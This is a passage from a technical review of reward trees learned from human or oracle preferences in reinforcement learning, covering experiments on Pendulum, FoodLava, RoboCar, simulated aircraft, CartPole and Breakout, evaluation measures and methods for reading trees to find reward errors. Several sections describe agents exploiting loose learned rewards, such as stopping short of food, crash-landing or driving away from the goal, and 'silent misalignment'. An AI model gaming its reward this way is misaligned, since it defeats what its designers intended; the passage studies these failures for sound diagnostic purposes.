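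### Results on four tasks

Bewley and Lecue tested both loops on four simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and holds it there. In LunarLander, it lands a craft gently. In FoodLava, a small maze, it should leave a lava region and reach food in a corner. In RoboCar, it must drive around four obstacles to a goal that moves between episodes.

The labels came either from an oracle or from people. The oracle assigned 90% confidence to the trajectory with the higher true return, or 50% if the returns were tied. People rated their preference on a scale from 0 to 10. For the offline experiment, 62 participants in an online survey each rated ten pairs per task, giving 620 labels per task. All the other experiments had a budget of 600 labels. The online experiment with human labels covered only two tasks and had one participant, an author of the paper.

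The entries below describe the final return under the ground-truth reward:

| Task | Offline, oracle | Offline, 62 people | Online, oracle | Online, one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | equal to pilot agent | slightly below offline oracle | slightly above offline oracle | not run |
| LunarLander | slightly below pilot agent | slightly below offline oracle | slightly below offline oracle | declined in run 1, near pilot agent in run 2 |
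| FoodLava | slightly below pilot agent | failed | slightly above offline oracle | declined in run 1, near pilot agent in run 2 |
| RoboCar | equal to pilot agent | failed | slightly below offline oracle | not run |

With oracle labels, trees recovered all four rewards well enough to train competent agents, and fixing the data in advance made little difference. The offline results provide less evidence than five independent runs per task would, because Bewley and Lecue trained all five agents on the same tree. The spread between those agents shows only how much agent training varies. In the online oracle experiments, each of the five agents had its own tree.

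Human labels worked on two tasks and failed on the other two. Participants' rankings of how hard it was to give feedback on each task predicted which ones would succeed. In FoodLava, the tree gave a high reward to the entire upper third of the maze. Most recorded trajectories that reached this area went on to the food, so uniform credit assignment could not distinguish approaching the food from reaching it, as with the corridor and the goal in the earlier example. The agent solved most of the maze but had no incentive to finish. The RoboCar tree had a similar flaw, and its agents sometimes never headed for the goal.

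These failures can't be attributed entirely to the human raters, because the experiment also changed how pairs were chosen. The survey ran for a week without refitting the tree, so the program chose pairs at random, whereas the oracle's pairs came from the optimistic rule. Bewley and Lecue expect that periodic updates would have improved the results.

In every tree learned from people, the rewards depended only on the state, although the method also allowed tests on the action. Bewley and Lecue are wary of generalizing from this, but it fits an earlier suggestion that people who teach machines pay more attention to states than to actions.

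### Fixing the reward too early

The online runs with a human rater initially failed in a different way. Bewley and Lecue fixed the tree after 100 trajectories and let the agent keep training, for another 300 episodes in FoodLava and 100 in LunarLander. The agent's return under the learned reward stayed high, but its true return gradually fell.

In both tasks, the best leaf covered more than the behaviour the rater wanted. In FoodLava, it extended beyond the edges of the food, and the agent sometimes stopped just short of the food. In LunarLander, it rewarded being close to the ground at any vertical speed, and the agent came down so fast that the landing counted as a crash under the true reward. The rater could have marked down such behaviour while the tree could still change, but once the tree was fixed, further training only made the agent better at exploiting the error.

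For the second run, they spread the same 600 labels over more of the training. The tree stayed open to changes for 300 trajectories in FoodLava and 190 in LunarLander, which lowered the number of labels per trajectory from 6 to 2 in FoodLava and about 3 in LunarLander. The best leaf in FoodLava shrank until it lay entirely inside the food region. The LunarLander tree rewarded slow descent and penalized vertical speeds beyond 0.55. In both tasks, the final true return nearly matched the pilot agent's, without the earlier decline.

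The explanation is plausible because an agent that exploits a loose leaf produces the trajectory that the data lacked, which in the corridor example was the one that stayed in the corridor. Someone collecting data offline has to think of recording that trajectory, but an agent learning online produces it by following the faulty reward, and a rater can judge it if one is still there.

The evidence for the repair is weaker than the explanation. The total length of training didn't change, so updating the tree for longer cut the agent's time with the fixed tree from 300 episodes to 100 in FoodLava and from 100 to 10 in LunarLander. A gradual decline over 100 episodes might not show up in 10. Each condition had a single run, and the rater was an author who had already seen the first run fail. With an oracle, a cut-off of 100 trajectories also did little harm on the same two tasks. A fairer test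 would keep the labels and the length of the fixed phase equal.

### Extending the old tree or growing a new one

Early labels can also have too much influence while the tree can still change. At each update, Bewley and Lecue start from the current tree, extend it to 100 leaves and prune it. Pruning removes the newest tests first, so the algorithm can easily revise recent tests but can replace the test at the root only by discarding the entire tree.

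The correct threshold in the robot example is one metre from the goal, but a threshold of two metres scored better on the variance criterion until a fourth trajectory was added. Extending the existing tree keeps the two-metre test and adds the one-metre test below it, giving three leaves. Growing the tree again from a single leaf puts the one-metre test first and gives two leaves.

An early test can also be right. In one FoodLava run with oracle labels, the root test was whether the horizontal position was at least 7.95, close to the food's true edge at 8. This test was already in place after the second batch, when the schedule had allotted only 23 labels. However, Bewley and colleagues found that extending the old tree locked it into poor initial solutions, so they regrow the tree from one leaf at every update. They give no figures for the comparison, but the order of pruning explains why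 the tree would get locked in.

Regrowing the tree makes its development harder to follow. Bewley and Lecue extended the tree instead, and most leaves survived each update, so they could diagram every split and merge in the FoodLava run. Four leaves merged into one in the fourth batch. Between the eighth and tenth batches, the algorithm split a leaf, merged it again and then split it at a better threshold, which produced the final leaf around the food. Another leaf kept its boundaries from the second batch onward while its reward rose slightly and its variance narrowed, so a person who had already checked it only had to watch its reward.

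After regrowth, a leaf may have no counterpart in the previous tree. A new threshold at the root can redraw every box below it, even if the rewards of most states barely change. Bewley and colleagues report that the rules nonetheless tend to stabilize, because each update adds a smaller share of new labels, but they don't measure this stability. A designer could measure it by scoring the same stored timesteps with both trees, and then reread the new tree only where the rewards differ noticeably.

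### An agent whose reward keeps moving

The agent also has to adapt when the tree changes. Bewley and Lecue trained their agent with soft actor-critic, a model-free algorithm, which learns what to do without learning to predict how the environment will respond. It stores past transitions in a buffer and uses them to train a network that estimates future reward. After the tree changes, these estimates still reflect the old tree, and so do any rewards stored in the buffer. Extending the tree causes this problem because new return estimates change the leaf rewards. Regrowing the tree can also move all the boundaries at once.

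Recomputing the stored rewards is a partial remedy. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) describes a system that learns a reward from a language model's preferences and relabels every stored transition whenever the reward model changes. With a tree, relabelling only requires looking up leaves, but the agent still has to relearn its estimates of future reward.

Bewley and colleagues avoid most of this relearning with a model-based algorithm called PETS. Five neural networks learn to predict the aircraft's next state from its current state and action. To choose an action, the program simulates 20 possible sequences of ten actions and adds up the current tree's rewards along each. It keeps the best five, samples new sequences closer to them and repeats this for ten rounds. It then carries out only the first action of the plan and plans again at the next timestep. A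 new tree changes how the program scores the predicted states but not the predictions, so the agent can act on it immediately.

On the one task used to compare the algorithms, turning an aircraft to fly in formation with another, PETS needed 200 episodes to reach the performance that soft actor-critic reached in about 50,000. The soft actor-critic run took nine hours, compared with 25 to 60 minutes for PETS, and a human rater would have spent most of those nine hours waiting, several minutes at a time, for the next pairs.

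The factor of 250 excludes the data used to train the prediction networks. Bewley and colleagues trained these networks beforehand on 100,000 transitions from random actions, equivalent to 5,000 episodes of 20 timesteps. Counting these, PETS needed about a tenth as many episodes as soft actor-critic. The pretraining requires neither a reward nor a rater, so it still saves the rater's time. But it worked because networks trained on random flight also predicted purposeful flight accurately. In a task where random actions never reach the interesting states, the networks would have to keep learning alongside the tree.

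The planner's settings also affect the labels. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, point out that how quickly the planner narrows its search determines whether the agent only exploits the current tree or also tries different behaviour that the rater might prefer. If the search narrows too quickly, the agent may never produce the trajectories that would correct the tree.

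### Soft trees and fixed data

Kalra and Brown trained all their published soft trees on fixed datasets. For CartPole, they recorded an agent that acted at random, generated labels from the true reward, fitted the tree and only then trained new agents. Nobody appears to have published an online version since.

An online soft tree would not need to be regrown when new labels arrived, because gradient descent could continue from the current parameters. Kalra and Brown count the need to regrow as a disadvantage of the axis-aligned method. But a soft tree's early splits can also become hard to change, because later labels have little effect on a node that already sends nearly every input the same way. An online version would have to keep its splits soft for longer, for instance by raising the steepness β only as labels accumulate.

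CartPole would be a good place to try growing the tree during learning. The random agent usually let the pole fall long before the cart reached the edge of the track, so the labels contained little information about the cart's position. An agent that had learned to balance the pole might drift further, and a rater could then rate the trajectories in which it left the track lower.

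## Measuring a reward tree against a neural network

When an oracle supplies the labels, the experimenter knows the true reward and can compare the learned reward with it. Bewley and colleagues made this comparison for trees and neural networks on three simulated flying tasks. They used four main measures, and a reward model can do well on one and badly on another.

### What each measure captures and misses

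The 0-1 loss is the share of labels that the model gets wrong, counting ties as wrong. It requires no ground truth, but it ignores how a return is spread over the timesteps. For instance, the tree that rewarded the corridor and the goal equally got its only label right, so its 0-1 loss is 0, even though an agent trained on it can stop in the corridor.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same trajectories, here by learned return and by true return. It is the number of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings minus the number ordered oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. If a model correctly orders two of the three pairs among trajectories A, B and C, tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. Without ties, tau equals 1 minus twice the share of misordered pairs, so it would give no information beyond the 0-1 loss on the same pairs.

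Bewley and colleagues compute the 0-1 loss on the labels used to fit the model, but compute tau on 200 separate trajectories per task. They generated these trajectories by having an agent plan with the true reward and randomly varying its planning effort, so they range from nearly optimal to barely better than random.

On the same 200 trajectories, they also correlate the learned reward with the true reward at every timestep. This is a stricter test, because rewards can differ at each timestep and still add up to the same return. Suppose the true rewards on the way to a goal are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the learned ones are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Both returns are 1, but the correlation is only 0.77. A low correlation isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent might learn faster from the learned rewards, which give it some feedback before it reaches the goal.

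These three measures judge a reward on trajectories that already exist. An agent that maximizes the reward may go somewhere else, for instance into a leaf whose reward is too high. The oracle regret ratio takes this into account, because it measures how well an agent performs after planning with or training on the learned reward:

regret ratio = (return with ground truth − return with learned reward) / (return with ground truth − return at random)

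The ground-truth reward scores all three returns. Suppose an agent gets −100 when it uses the ground truth, −600 when it acts at random and −160 when it uses the learned reward. The ratio is then

(−100 + 160) / (−100 + 600) = 60 / 500 = 0.12

A ratio of 0 means the learned reward works as well as the true one, and a ratio of 1 means it works no better than acting at random. The ratio is negative if the learned reward works better than the true one.

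The ratio also depends on the random agent's score. If that score were −1,100 instead of −600, the same 60-point loss would give a ratio of 0.06, so ratios from different tasks aren't strictly comparable. The learning algorithm matters too. When Bewley and colleagues replaced their planning agent with soft actor-critic on one task, trees grown with the variance criterion seemed to do best in short runs and worst in long ones.

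### Three flying tasks

In each task, the agent controls the pitch, roll, yaw and thrust of a simulated jet and makes about one decision per second. A second aircraft serves as the reference. Bewley and colleagues do not claim that the simplified physics is realistic.

In Follow, the reference aircraft flies in a straight line, in the opposite direction to the agent's initial course, and the agent has to turn and fly alongside it. The true reward is

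−(distance + 0.05 × closing speed + 10 × up error)

where the up error is the angle between the upward axes of the two aircraft.

In Chase, the reference aircraft moves erratically, and the agent should stay 20 units away from it, keep it in view and not fly too low:

−(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50)

In Land, the reference marks the ideal landing position on a runway. The true reward subtracts four fixed penalties and eleven weighted terms, such as altitude, heading error and thrust. The largest fixed penalty, 10, applies when the aircraft touches the ground before the runway. Bewley and colleagues spent several hours making sure these formulas produced reasonable behaviour, and they cite this effort as a reason to learn rewards instead.

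A transition consists of 78 numbers: 37 for the state before the action, 4 for the action and 37 for the state after it. Aerospace engineers advised on reducing these to 30 features, which both the trees and the networks received. Follow's true reward uses three of the features, Chase's four and Land's thirteen, so part of the problem is finding the relevant ones. The features probably help trees more than networks. The distance between the two aircraft, for example, is a single feature, but a tree given only their coordinates would need many tests to approximate it.

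Bewley and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, using 1,000 oracle labels on 200 trajectories in each run. The network had three layers of 256 units and was trained for 100 gradient steps on the Bradley-Terry loss after every episode. Trees and networks had the same planner, method of choosing pairs and label budget.

### The regret table

The table gives the median and the lowest regret ratio of the ten repeats. Lower is better.

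| Task | Statistic | Neural network | Tree, 0-1 criterion | Tree, variance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | median | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Follow | lowest | −0.010 | 0.057 | 0.158 |
| Chase | median | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Chase | lowest | −0.051 | −0.011 | 0.065 |
| Land | median | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| Land | lowest | −0.030 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

The 2022 paper reports one of these ratios inconsistently. The text gives 0.158 for the best Follow tree grown with the 0-1 criterion, but the table lists that value under the variance criterion. Bewley and colleagues' 2023 paper on aircraft handling repeats the table and omits the number from the text, so the table is probably right.

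The network has the lowest median on every task. The median for a tree with the 0-1 criterion is between 0.036 and 0.12 higher. The 0-1 criterion gives a lower median than the variance criterion on every task, by 0.164 on Follow, 0.086 on Chase and only 0.012 on Land. The lowest value among the ten trees matters less in practice, because picking the best tree this way requires knowing the true reward.

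Some ratios are negative because the agent did better with the learned reward than with the true one. The paper suggests that the learned reward may sometimes guide the agent better towards good behaviour. This is plausible because the planner simulates only ten steps ahead, so a reward that indicates early what will work out well later can help it.

The trees ended up with about 20 leaves. Those grown with the variance criterion expanded quickly at first and then levelled off or shrank, while those grown with the 0-1 criterion grew more slowly, which suggests that they overfit less when labels are few. In the 2023 paper, tree sizes developed similarly in all repeats, and most agents stopped improving well before the 200th episode. Its networks had only a slight lead on Chase and Land, and the interquartile ranges of the runs overlapped.

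Bewley and colleagues also plotted 500 trajectories from the best model of each kind. On Follow, the 0-1 tree's trajectories were almost indistinguishable from the network's, although the two models had different regret ratios. Agents using the variance tree sometimes failed to reach the target position and didn't reliably level out. On Chase, the agent using the best 0-1 tree dropped below the safe altitude in only 8 of 500 flights.

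### Better predictions without better flying

On the Follow and Land tasks, trees grown with the 0-1 criterion had lower 0-1 loss than the networks but higher regret. Bewley and colleagues conclude that reproducing the labels and learning a good policy are different problems.

The algorithm built the tree to lower the 0-1 loss, while the network minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss. The comparison uses the labels on which both models were trained, so it measures how well they fit, not how well they generalize. On the separate trajectories, the networks sometimes had higher correlations than the trees and sometimes did about as well.

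The other possible reason is that a tree's reward is constant within each leaf. Suppose a leaf on Follow covers all distances from 20 to 40. If every plan the agent considers stays in that leaf, the tree gives them all the same score, and the agent cannot tell that a distance of 21 is better than one of 39. Checking the tree against the preference labels may hardly reveal this problem, because complete flights usually spend different amounts of time in each leaf and so get different scores. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't apply everywhere. The best Chase tree, for example, had no distance threshold below 43.3 but still achieved a negative regret ratio.

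Rank correlation doesn't perfectly predict regret either. Bewley and colleagues mapped all 30 models for each task, placing models close together if they ranked the separate trajectories similarly. Models farther from the oracle tended to produce worse agents, but there were exceptions.

Studies of other reward models have also found only a loose connection between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of agents trained on it. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024), a higher Kendall's tau did not necessarily lead to better agents. *ResponseRank* (2025), however, reports improvements in both. Learning from the strength of preferences as well generally made its reward models more accurate on three simulated robots and a highway-merging task, and the agents trained on them also improved. A low 0-1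 loss is therefore encouraging, but it cannot replace testing the agent.

### Do trees catch up when the reward is less linear?

The gap in median regret between the network and the 0-1 tree is 0.120 on Follow, 0.070 on Chase and 0.036 on Land. Follow's true reward is a linear formula, while those of Chase and Land have more terms and more sudden jumps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks as the true reward becomes more complex and less linear, but say this needs further experiments.

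Trees fit smooth slopes poorly, as the results of *DT-PBO* showed, but they can represent a penalty below a certain altitude with a single test.

Still, three tasks are very little evidence for a trend, and they also differ in how the reference aircraft moves, how many features matter and whether episodes can end early. Even Land's reward is mostly a weighted sum of features, like Follow's, so its complexity comes from the number of terms and the four penalties. The regret ratio could also produce part of the trend. On Chase, an aircraft that stays below the safe altitude for a whole episode loses 2,000 points. If random agents often fly that low, the ratio's denominator is large, so the same flaw in a learned reward gives a smaller ratio.

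In the correlation plots, the gap narrows partly because the networks get worse. In the regret table, it narrows mostly because the trees improve. From Follow to Land, the 0-1 tree's median improves by 0.070, while the network's worsens by 0.014. A better test would keep Follow's aircraft, starting positions and features, and add penalties to its reward one at a time. If the gap shrank with each penalty, the shape of the reward would be the likely cause.

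### Fewer labels and worse labels

The oracle makes no errors and answers 1,000 questions, which is more than can be expected of a person. Bewley and colleagues therefore reduced the data in two ways and corrupted the labels in two others, running five repeats of each setting.

They first varied the number of labels with trajectories fixed at 200, then the number of trajectories with labels fixed at 1,000. Exceeding these standard amounts helped little, and cutting either to a quarter caused no major drop. With 250 labels, each trajectory appears in 2.5 comparisons on average instead of 10. With 50 trajectories, 1,000 labels cover about four-fifths of all possible pairs, but the behaviour is less varied.

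They then made the oracle noisy by drawing its answers from the Bradley-Terry model. For all three tasks, performance held up until about 20% of the answers were wrong. They calibrated this error rate using the 200 separate trajectories, whose quality varies widely. Flights late in training are probably more alike and therefore harder to rank, so the share of wrong answers during training may have been higher.

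This noise is relatively harmless, however, because it mostly affects comparisons between flights of nearly equal quality, where an error does little damage. At a temperature of 1, the oracle errs 38% of the time if two returns differ by 0.5, but only 2% of the time if they differ by 4. A person who consistently overlooks one aspect of a flight could do more harm with fewer errors, because the tree would learn the oversight.

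The short-sighted oracle is more like such a person. It gives the earlier timesteps of a flight less weight than the later ones. With a discount of 0.9 per timestep, for example, the first of 20 timesteps would have about 14% of the weight of the last. Trees and networks both performed well despite this bias too.

The networks remained better in most settings, but their lead tended to shrink as conditions got harder, except in rank correlation with a noisy oracle. The trees' results also changed more smoothly from one setting to the next and varied less between repeats. Bewley and colleagues conclude that trees are at least as robust as networks and may be slightly more so. This is encouraging for work with people, but trees that succeed with an oracle can still fail with human labels, as Bewley and Lecue found.

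### When the labels come from people

Without a ground-truth reward, nobody can calculate the correlation per timestep or the oracle regret ratio. The 0-1 loss can still be calculated, but it should be measured on held-out labels, preferably for trajectories that weren't used in training either. A small test set gives only a rough estimate. If a tree gets 20% of 100 held-out labels wrong, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish it from a tree that gets 23% wrong.

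Kendall's tau also remains if the human's judgements take the place of the true ranking. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call this the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the human agree, Q the number on which they disagree, X the number tied only under the reward and Y the number tied only for the human. Suppose a tree agrees with seven of ten labels, contradicts one and ties on two. The coefficient is 6 / √(10 × 8) = 0.67. If the tree contradicted three labels instead and had no ties, it would be 0.4. The 0-1 loss is 30% both times. This difference matters for small trees, which produce a tie whenever two trajectories spend the same number of timesteps in each leaf. Networks almost never produce exact ties.

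Muslimani and colleagues gave the coefficient to 11 reinforcement learning practitioners who had to choose between reward functions. With it, they were 41% more likely to pick one that produced good agents. The study did not include reward trees.

Other researchers now use the coefficient to compare learned rewards with known ones. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) did so on three simulated control tasks:

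| Task | PEBBLE | R4, the paper's own method |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Humanoid, standing | 0.35 | 0.63 |

Bewley and colleagues copied the network design of PEBBLE, a 2021 method, for their comparison. R4 did better than PEBBLE on two tasks and worse on the third, so a newer network method might widen the gap between networks and trees on some tasks but not others. Nobody appears to have compared a reward tree for control tasks with any network method from 2025 or 2026.

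Another check, which needs no ground truth, is to fit several trees to separate sets of trajectories and labels and see whether they rank new trajectories the same way. If the rankings differ, the data do not settle how to rank those trajectories, but agreement is weaker evidence because all the trees may have learned the same mistake. People can also watch flights from an agent trained on a tree and one trained on a network, without knowing which is which, and compare them. This would test what the designer cares about, but it requires training an agent for every reward and cannot show how the agent would behave in new conditions.

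No such comparison exists for the flying tasks. The 2023 paper leaves the preferences of real pilots to future work, and Bewley's doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, awarded in January 2024, still lists thorough user evaluations in real-world domains as future work. Pilots may also disagree about what good flying is. If two pilots disagree on 20% of pairs, any prediction on those pairs is wrong for one of them, so a single tree gets at least 10% of their combined labels wrong. The 2023 paper therefore proposes learning a separate tree for each expert and comparing the trees.

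## Reading the leaves to find errors in the reward

A high regret ratio shows that a reward is faulty but not where the fault lies, and a low ratio applies only to the conditions tested. A designer can also look for faults directly by reading the reward tree's tests and leaf values, in principle before any agent trains on it. Bewley and Lecue, Bewley and colleagues, and Kalra and Brown all found errors this way, some of which had no visible effect on how the agent behaved.

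### Tools for an axis-aligned tree

The most basic tool is a list of the tree's rules. The path from the root to a leaf is a condition, such as "height below 1 metre and downward speed of at least 0.5 metres per second" in the landing example, and the leaf gives the reward, here −2. The conditions for leaves of similar value, joined with "or", describe everything the reward favours or penalizes. A reader can compare each threshold with the task and look for features that shouldn't matter and boundaries that are missing.

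Because each leaf is a box, Bewley and Lecue also plot two features against each other and draw every leaf as a rectangle coloured by its reward. If the tree tests other features too, the rectangles can overlap, and the plot shows their average colour there, weighted by the number of recorded timesteps in each leaf. Two leaves worth +1 and −1 with 50 timesteps each would look neutral where they overlap, so it is worth checking the plot against the rules. In the FoodLava maze, one tree fitted to oracle labels had nine leaves whose rectangles matched the maze, with negative rewards over the lava and positive ones around the food. But the highest-reward rectangle extended too far vertically, and trajectories drawn over the plot showed that the agents sometimes ended just below the food.

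The rules and rectangles require only the tree, but other tools also need an agent's training history. A heatmap with one row per leaf and one column per episode shows how many timesteps the agent spent in each leaf. Multiplying each row by its leaf's reward shows how much reward the leaf contributed, and summing each column then gives the ordinary learning curve. In one successful FoodLava run, the agent still split its time about equally between the food leaf and another leaf at episode 100, but from about episode 250 it spent most of its time in the food leaf. In the occasional later failures, it got stuck in one particular leaf.

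A report card does the same in words for a single episode. For the six-step landing described at the start, it would list the timesteps and the total reward in each of the three leaves.

Each leaf value in an axis-aligned tree is an average of credits, so a reader can trace a suspicious value back to the trajectories that visited the leaf, and then from their return estimates to the preference labels.

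### Tools for a soft tree

A node in a soft tree has no single threshold. When the input has only two features, Kalra and Brown plot the node's routing probability over both as a heatmap. For images, they use the pixel heatmaps mentioned earlier. If the node has bias b and a pixel has weight w, switching that pixel on in a blank picture changes the routing probability from σ(βb) to σ(β(w + b)), so the heatmap essentially shows the node's weights.

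This worked well in the gridworld with digits from 0 to 3. With range leaves, the root uses pixels in the lower centre to send 1s and 2s left and 0s and 3s right. Its left child separates 1s from 2s by the vertical stroke of the 1, and its right child separates 0s from 3s by the left curve of the 0 and the middle cusp of the 3. These splits, and leaf rewards close to the true digit values, show that the tree responds to the right features.

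Heatmaps give mixed results on Atari games, so Kalra and Brown use a "synthetic trace" there. They sort a set of states by their probability of going left at a node and compare the two ends of the row. The method needs only a node's outputs, so it also works for convolutional nodes. For Atari they show only the first and last frame of each row. The reader has to work out which difference between the frames matters, and this gets harder in larger trees. In the ten-digit tree, the root roughly separates digits with vertical strokes from round ones, but 2s, 3s, 5s and 8s appear on both sides because people write them differently. Kalra and Brown concede that it is hard to tell exactly how this tree routes its inputs.

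### A car that earns reward for facing away from its goal

In RoboCar, a car has to steer around obstacles to a goal. The true reward penalizes distance from the goal and contact with an obstacle, and adds 1 for each timestep within 2 units of the goal. Agents trained on the tree that Bewley and Lecue fitted to the survey participants' labels sometimes reached the goal. At other times they did not move towards it and seemed only to keep their vertical position close to 0.

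The tree's first two tests sensibly give the highest reward within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller positive reward within 5.84 units. Farther away, the rules go wrong in two ways. The tree penalizes vertical positions outside −1.64 to 1.68, a narrow corridor around the car's starting position. Inside the corridor, it gives a positive reward only if the bearing to the goal is below −2.15 or at least 2.18 radians, meaning the goal is more than about 123 degrees away from the direction the car is facing.

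Both faults are examples of causal confusion, in which the learned reward favours something that accompanies good behaviour in the data instead of what makes it good. The corridor fault arises because the car always starts facing right, which makes goals on the right easier to reach. In most of the recorded trajectories that reached a goal, the car drove straight ahead and rarely left the corridor.

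The reward for facing away has a different origin. Many successful trajectories first turned away from the goal to get around an obstacle, while many failures drove straight at the goal and got stuck against an obstacle for many timesteps. Some invented numbers show how the credit formula turns this into a reward. Suppose every timestep of a successful trajectory has a credit of 0.5 and every timestep of a failed one 0.1. Far from the goal, the successful trajectory spends 40 timesteps facing away and 20 facing the goal, and the failed one spends 10 and 190. The leaf rewards are then

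r(facing away) = (40 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1) / 50 = 0.42
r(facing the goal) = (20 × 0.5 + 190 × 0.1) / 210 = 0.14

The two real thresholds are almost symmetrical, which Bewley and Lecue take as a sign of a systematic cause. Another bearing test, at −0.676, has no counterpart on the other side. They could not explain it and attribute it to a random imbalance in the data. A better tree would have tested for contact with an obstacle, a feature that was available. They are not sure why the algorithm didn't choose it, but suggest that the participants may not have penalized collisions consistently.

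The training history shows how the faulty leaves affected one agent. By episode 50, it had learned to avoid two leaves with negative rewards, and it then mostly settled for two others with moderate positive rewards. Its visits to the goal leaf increased slowly, peaked around episode 700 of 1,000 and then declined. The report cards for episodes 950 and 975 show why training didn't correct this. Both episodes ranked in the top 10% by learned return. In episode 950, the agent earned reward at the goal, but in episode 975 it spent every timestep in a single leaf, driving straight ahead with the goal behind it.

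Bewley and Lecue knew the agents had failed before they examined the tree, so this case shows that a tree can explain a failure but not that a reader would have predicted it. They argue that the corridor rule would disappear with different starting directions or more balanced data. One of their online runs with oracle labels is consistent with this, because its tree rewarded being near the goal and facing it, almost symmetrically to the left and right. But that run changed both the source of the labels and the trajectories, so it doesn't show which change helped.

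### What a chasing aircraft's tree learned and missed

In the Chase task, Bewley and colleagues knew the true reward behind the labels, so they could check every rule against it. They examined the tree with the lowest regret ratio, which has 17 leaves. The true reward depends on four of the 30 features, and the tree uses all four, broadly in the right direction. For example, a smaller line-of-sight error leads to leaves with higher rewards. The tree also contains the correct altitude limit of 50 and gives low rewards below it, which is consistent with the agent rarely flying below that limit.

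The tree misses the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft. Its lowest distance threshold is 43.3, so its distance tests cannot separate 20 from 43, although the true reward differs by 23 points per timestep. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the data contained too few comparisons that depended on this difference. The gap was not visible in the agent's score, because this tree's regret ratio was slightly negative. The tree also uses features that are absent from the true reward, which the researchers call a degree of causal confusion. Some of these may help the agent, such as the tree's penalty for a positive closing speed, which occurs when the other aircraft is getting farther away.

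The oddest leaf contains a single timestep, recorded at a distance of more than 73. It belongs to trajectory 77, the eighth best of the 200 by true return, and uniform credit assignment gave this poor timestep an equal share of the trajectory's high score. Bewley and colleagues suspect that the tree-growing procedure chose a bad split here. Such a split can look worthwhile because giving one timestep a high reward may raise its trajectory's predicted return above those of several others. Since each trajectory appears in about ten comparisons, this can correct several predicted labels at once. Sorting the leaves by how many timesteps and trajectories they contain is enough to find such a leaf, even without the true reward.

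Another plot compares the tree's reward with the true reward at every recorded timestep. Each leaf appears as a horizontal line because its reward is constant. The overall correlation is 0.903, but one leaf covers a wide range of true rewards, including several very low ones, which suggests that it needs another split, perhaps at the altitude limit. This plot can only be made when the true reward is known.

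The tree can also be used to explain the rewards for a single flight. Trajectory 191 is a rare flight that breaks the altitude limit. Over its first 16 timesteps, the reward gradually rises as the distance falls to between 43.3 and 73. It then drops sharply as the aircraft goes below an altitude of 50. Bewley and colleagues turn this into a short text that lists the rules in force at each timestep, laid out like a nested computer program. They suggest the text might be useful to a pilot.

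Tracing also works in the other direction, from a leaf to the comparisons behind its reward. A leaf for flight below the altitude limit contains 30 timesteps from four trajectories. To find out why its reward is so much lower than its sibling leaf's, Bewley and colleagues looked for labelled comparisons between a trajectory that visited one leaf and a trajectory that visited the other. They found 49, and in every one the oracle preferred the trajectory that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf. This held even in some pairs where the preferred trajectory had a low overall return estimate.

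All 49 labels concern the same four low flights, so they are not 49 independent pieces of evidence. If those flights had shared another fault, the labels alone would not have been enough to separate its effect from that of altitude. Here the true reward includes an altitude penalty, which confirms that altitude matters. A designer working with human raters would need more low flights, including some that are good in other respects.

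### The right policy for the wrong reason

In CartPole, a faulty reward can go unnoticed even when the agent scores perfectly. The true reward is 1 for every timestep when the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole is within 12 degrees of upright. Kalra and Brown recorded 200 timesteps per trajectory even if the pole fell, because stopping early would have revealed information about the reward. The random agent rarely drove the cart out of range before dropping the pole, so pole angle alone explained most of the labels.

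In the heatmaps of the tree's three nodes, the routing probability depends mostly on pole angle. Small angles lead to a reward of 1, but no boundary marks the permitted range of cart positions. To test this reading, Kalra and Brown compared normal starts, within 0.05 of the centre, with starts between 2.35 and 2.45, right at the limit:

| Start and measure | Soft tree | Hard tree | Neural network | Ground truth |
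|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, mean return | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 | 200.0 |
| Edge, mean return | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 | 172.0 |
| Edge, interquartile mean | 8.3 | 7.9 | 8.8 | 185.3 |

Starting from the edge, agents trained on the learned rewards balanced the pole but did not keep the cart within the range. The agent trained on the true reward moved the cart back into the range and lost little. The network's mean is higher than the trees' only because a few runs did much better, and its interquartile mean is about the same.

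Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, meaning that the learned reward is wrong but still produces good behaviour under the conditions tested. They compare it to a silent bug in a program. The network had the same fault, but they found it only by training agents and starting them at the edge, whereas they could see it in the tree before training any agents. They therefore describe reward trees as a kind of "alignment debugger". In this case, however, they already knew that the data contained little information about the cart's position, so they knew which boundary to look for.

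The tree was also too small to represent the true reward. The region that earns the reward is a box with four sides, but a leaf at depth 2 has only two straight boundaries, so no combination of the four leaves can reproduce the box, however good the data. Tree size is probably not the main cause, though, because the more flexible neural network also failed at the edge.

### Missing bricks and a yellow flash

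In Breakout, the player scores by hitting bricks with a ball. Kalra and Brown found no sign that their tree had learned to recognize a hit. At the root of the tree trained without the balance penalty, the frames most likely to go left had many bricks missing, and those most likely to go right had few. The tree rewards missing bricks, and the tree trained with the penalty showed a similar pattern. This is another case of causal confusion, because better play leaves more bricks missing but the points come from the hits.

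With this reward, an agent that has cleared many bricks keeps collecting the higher reward on every frame, whether or not it hits another. In ordinary play, the agent can hardly keep the ball moving without hitting bricks, which may be why the error does little harm. Kalra and Brown also class this as silent misalignment, but the evidence is weaker than in CartPole. The Breakout scores varied enormously between runs, and no test separated missing bricks from hits. Such a test could start the agent in front of a half-cleared wall and count how many bricks it hits.

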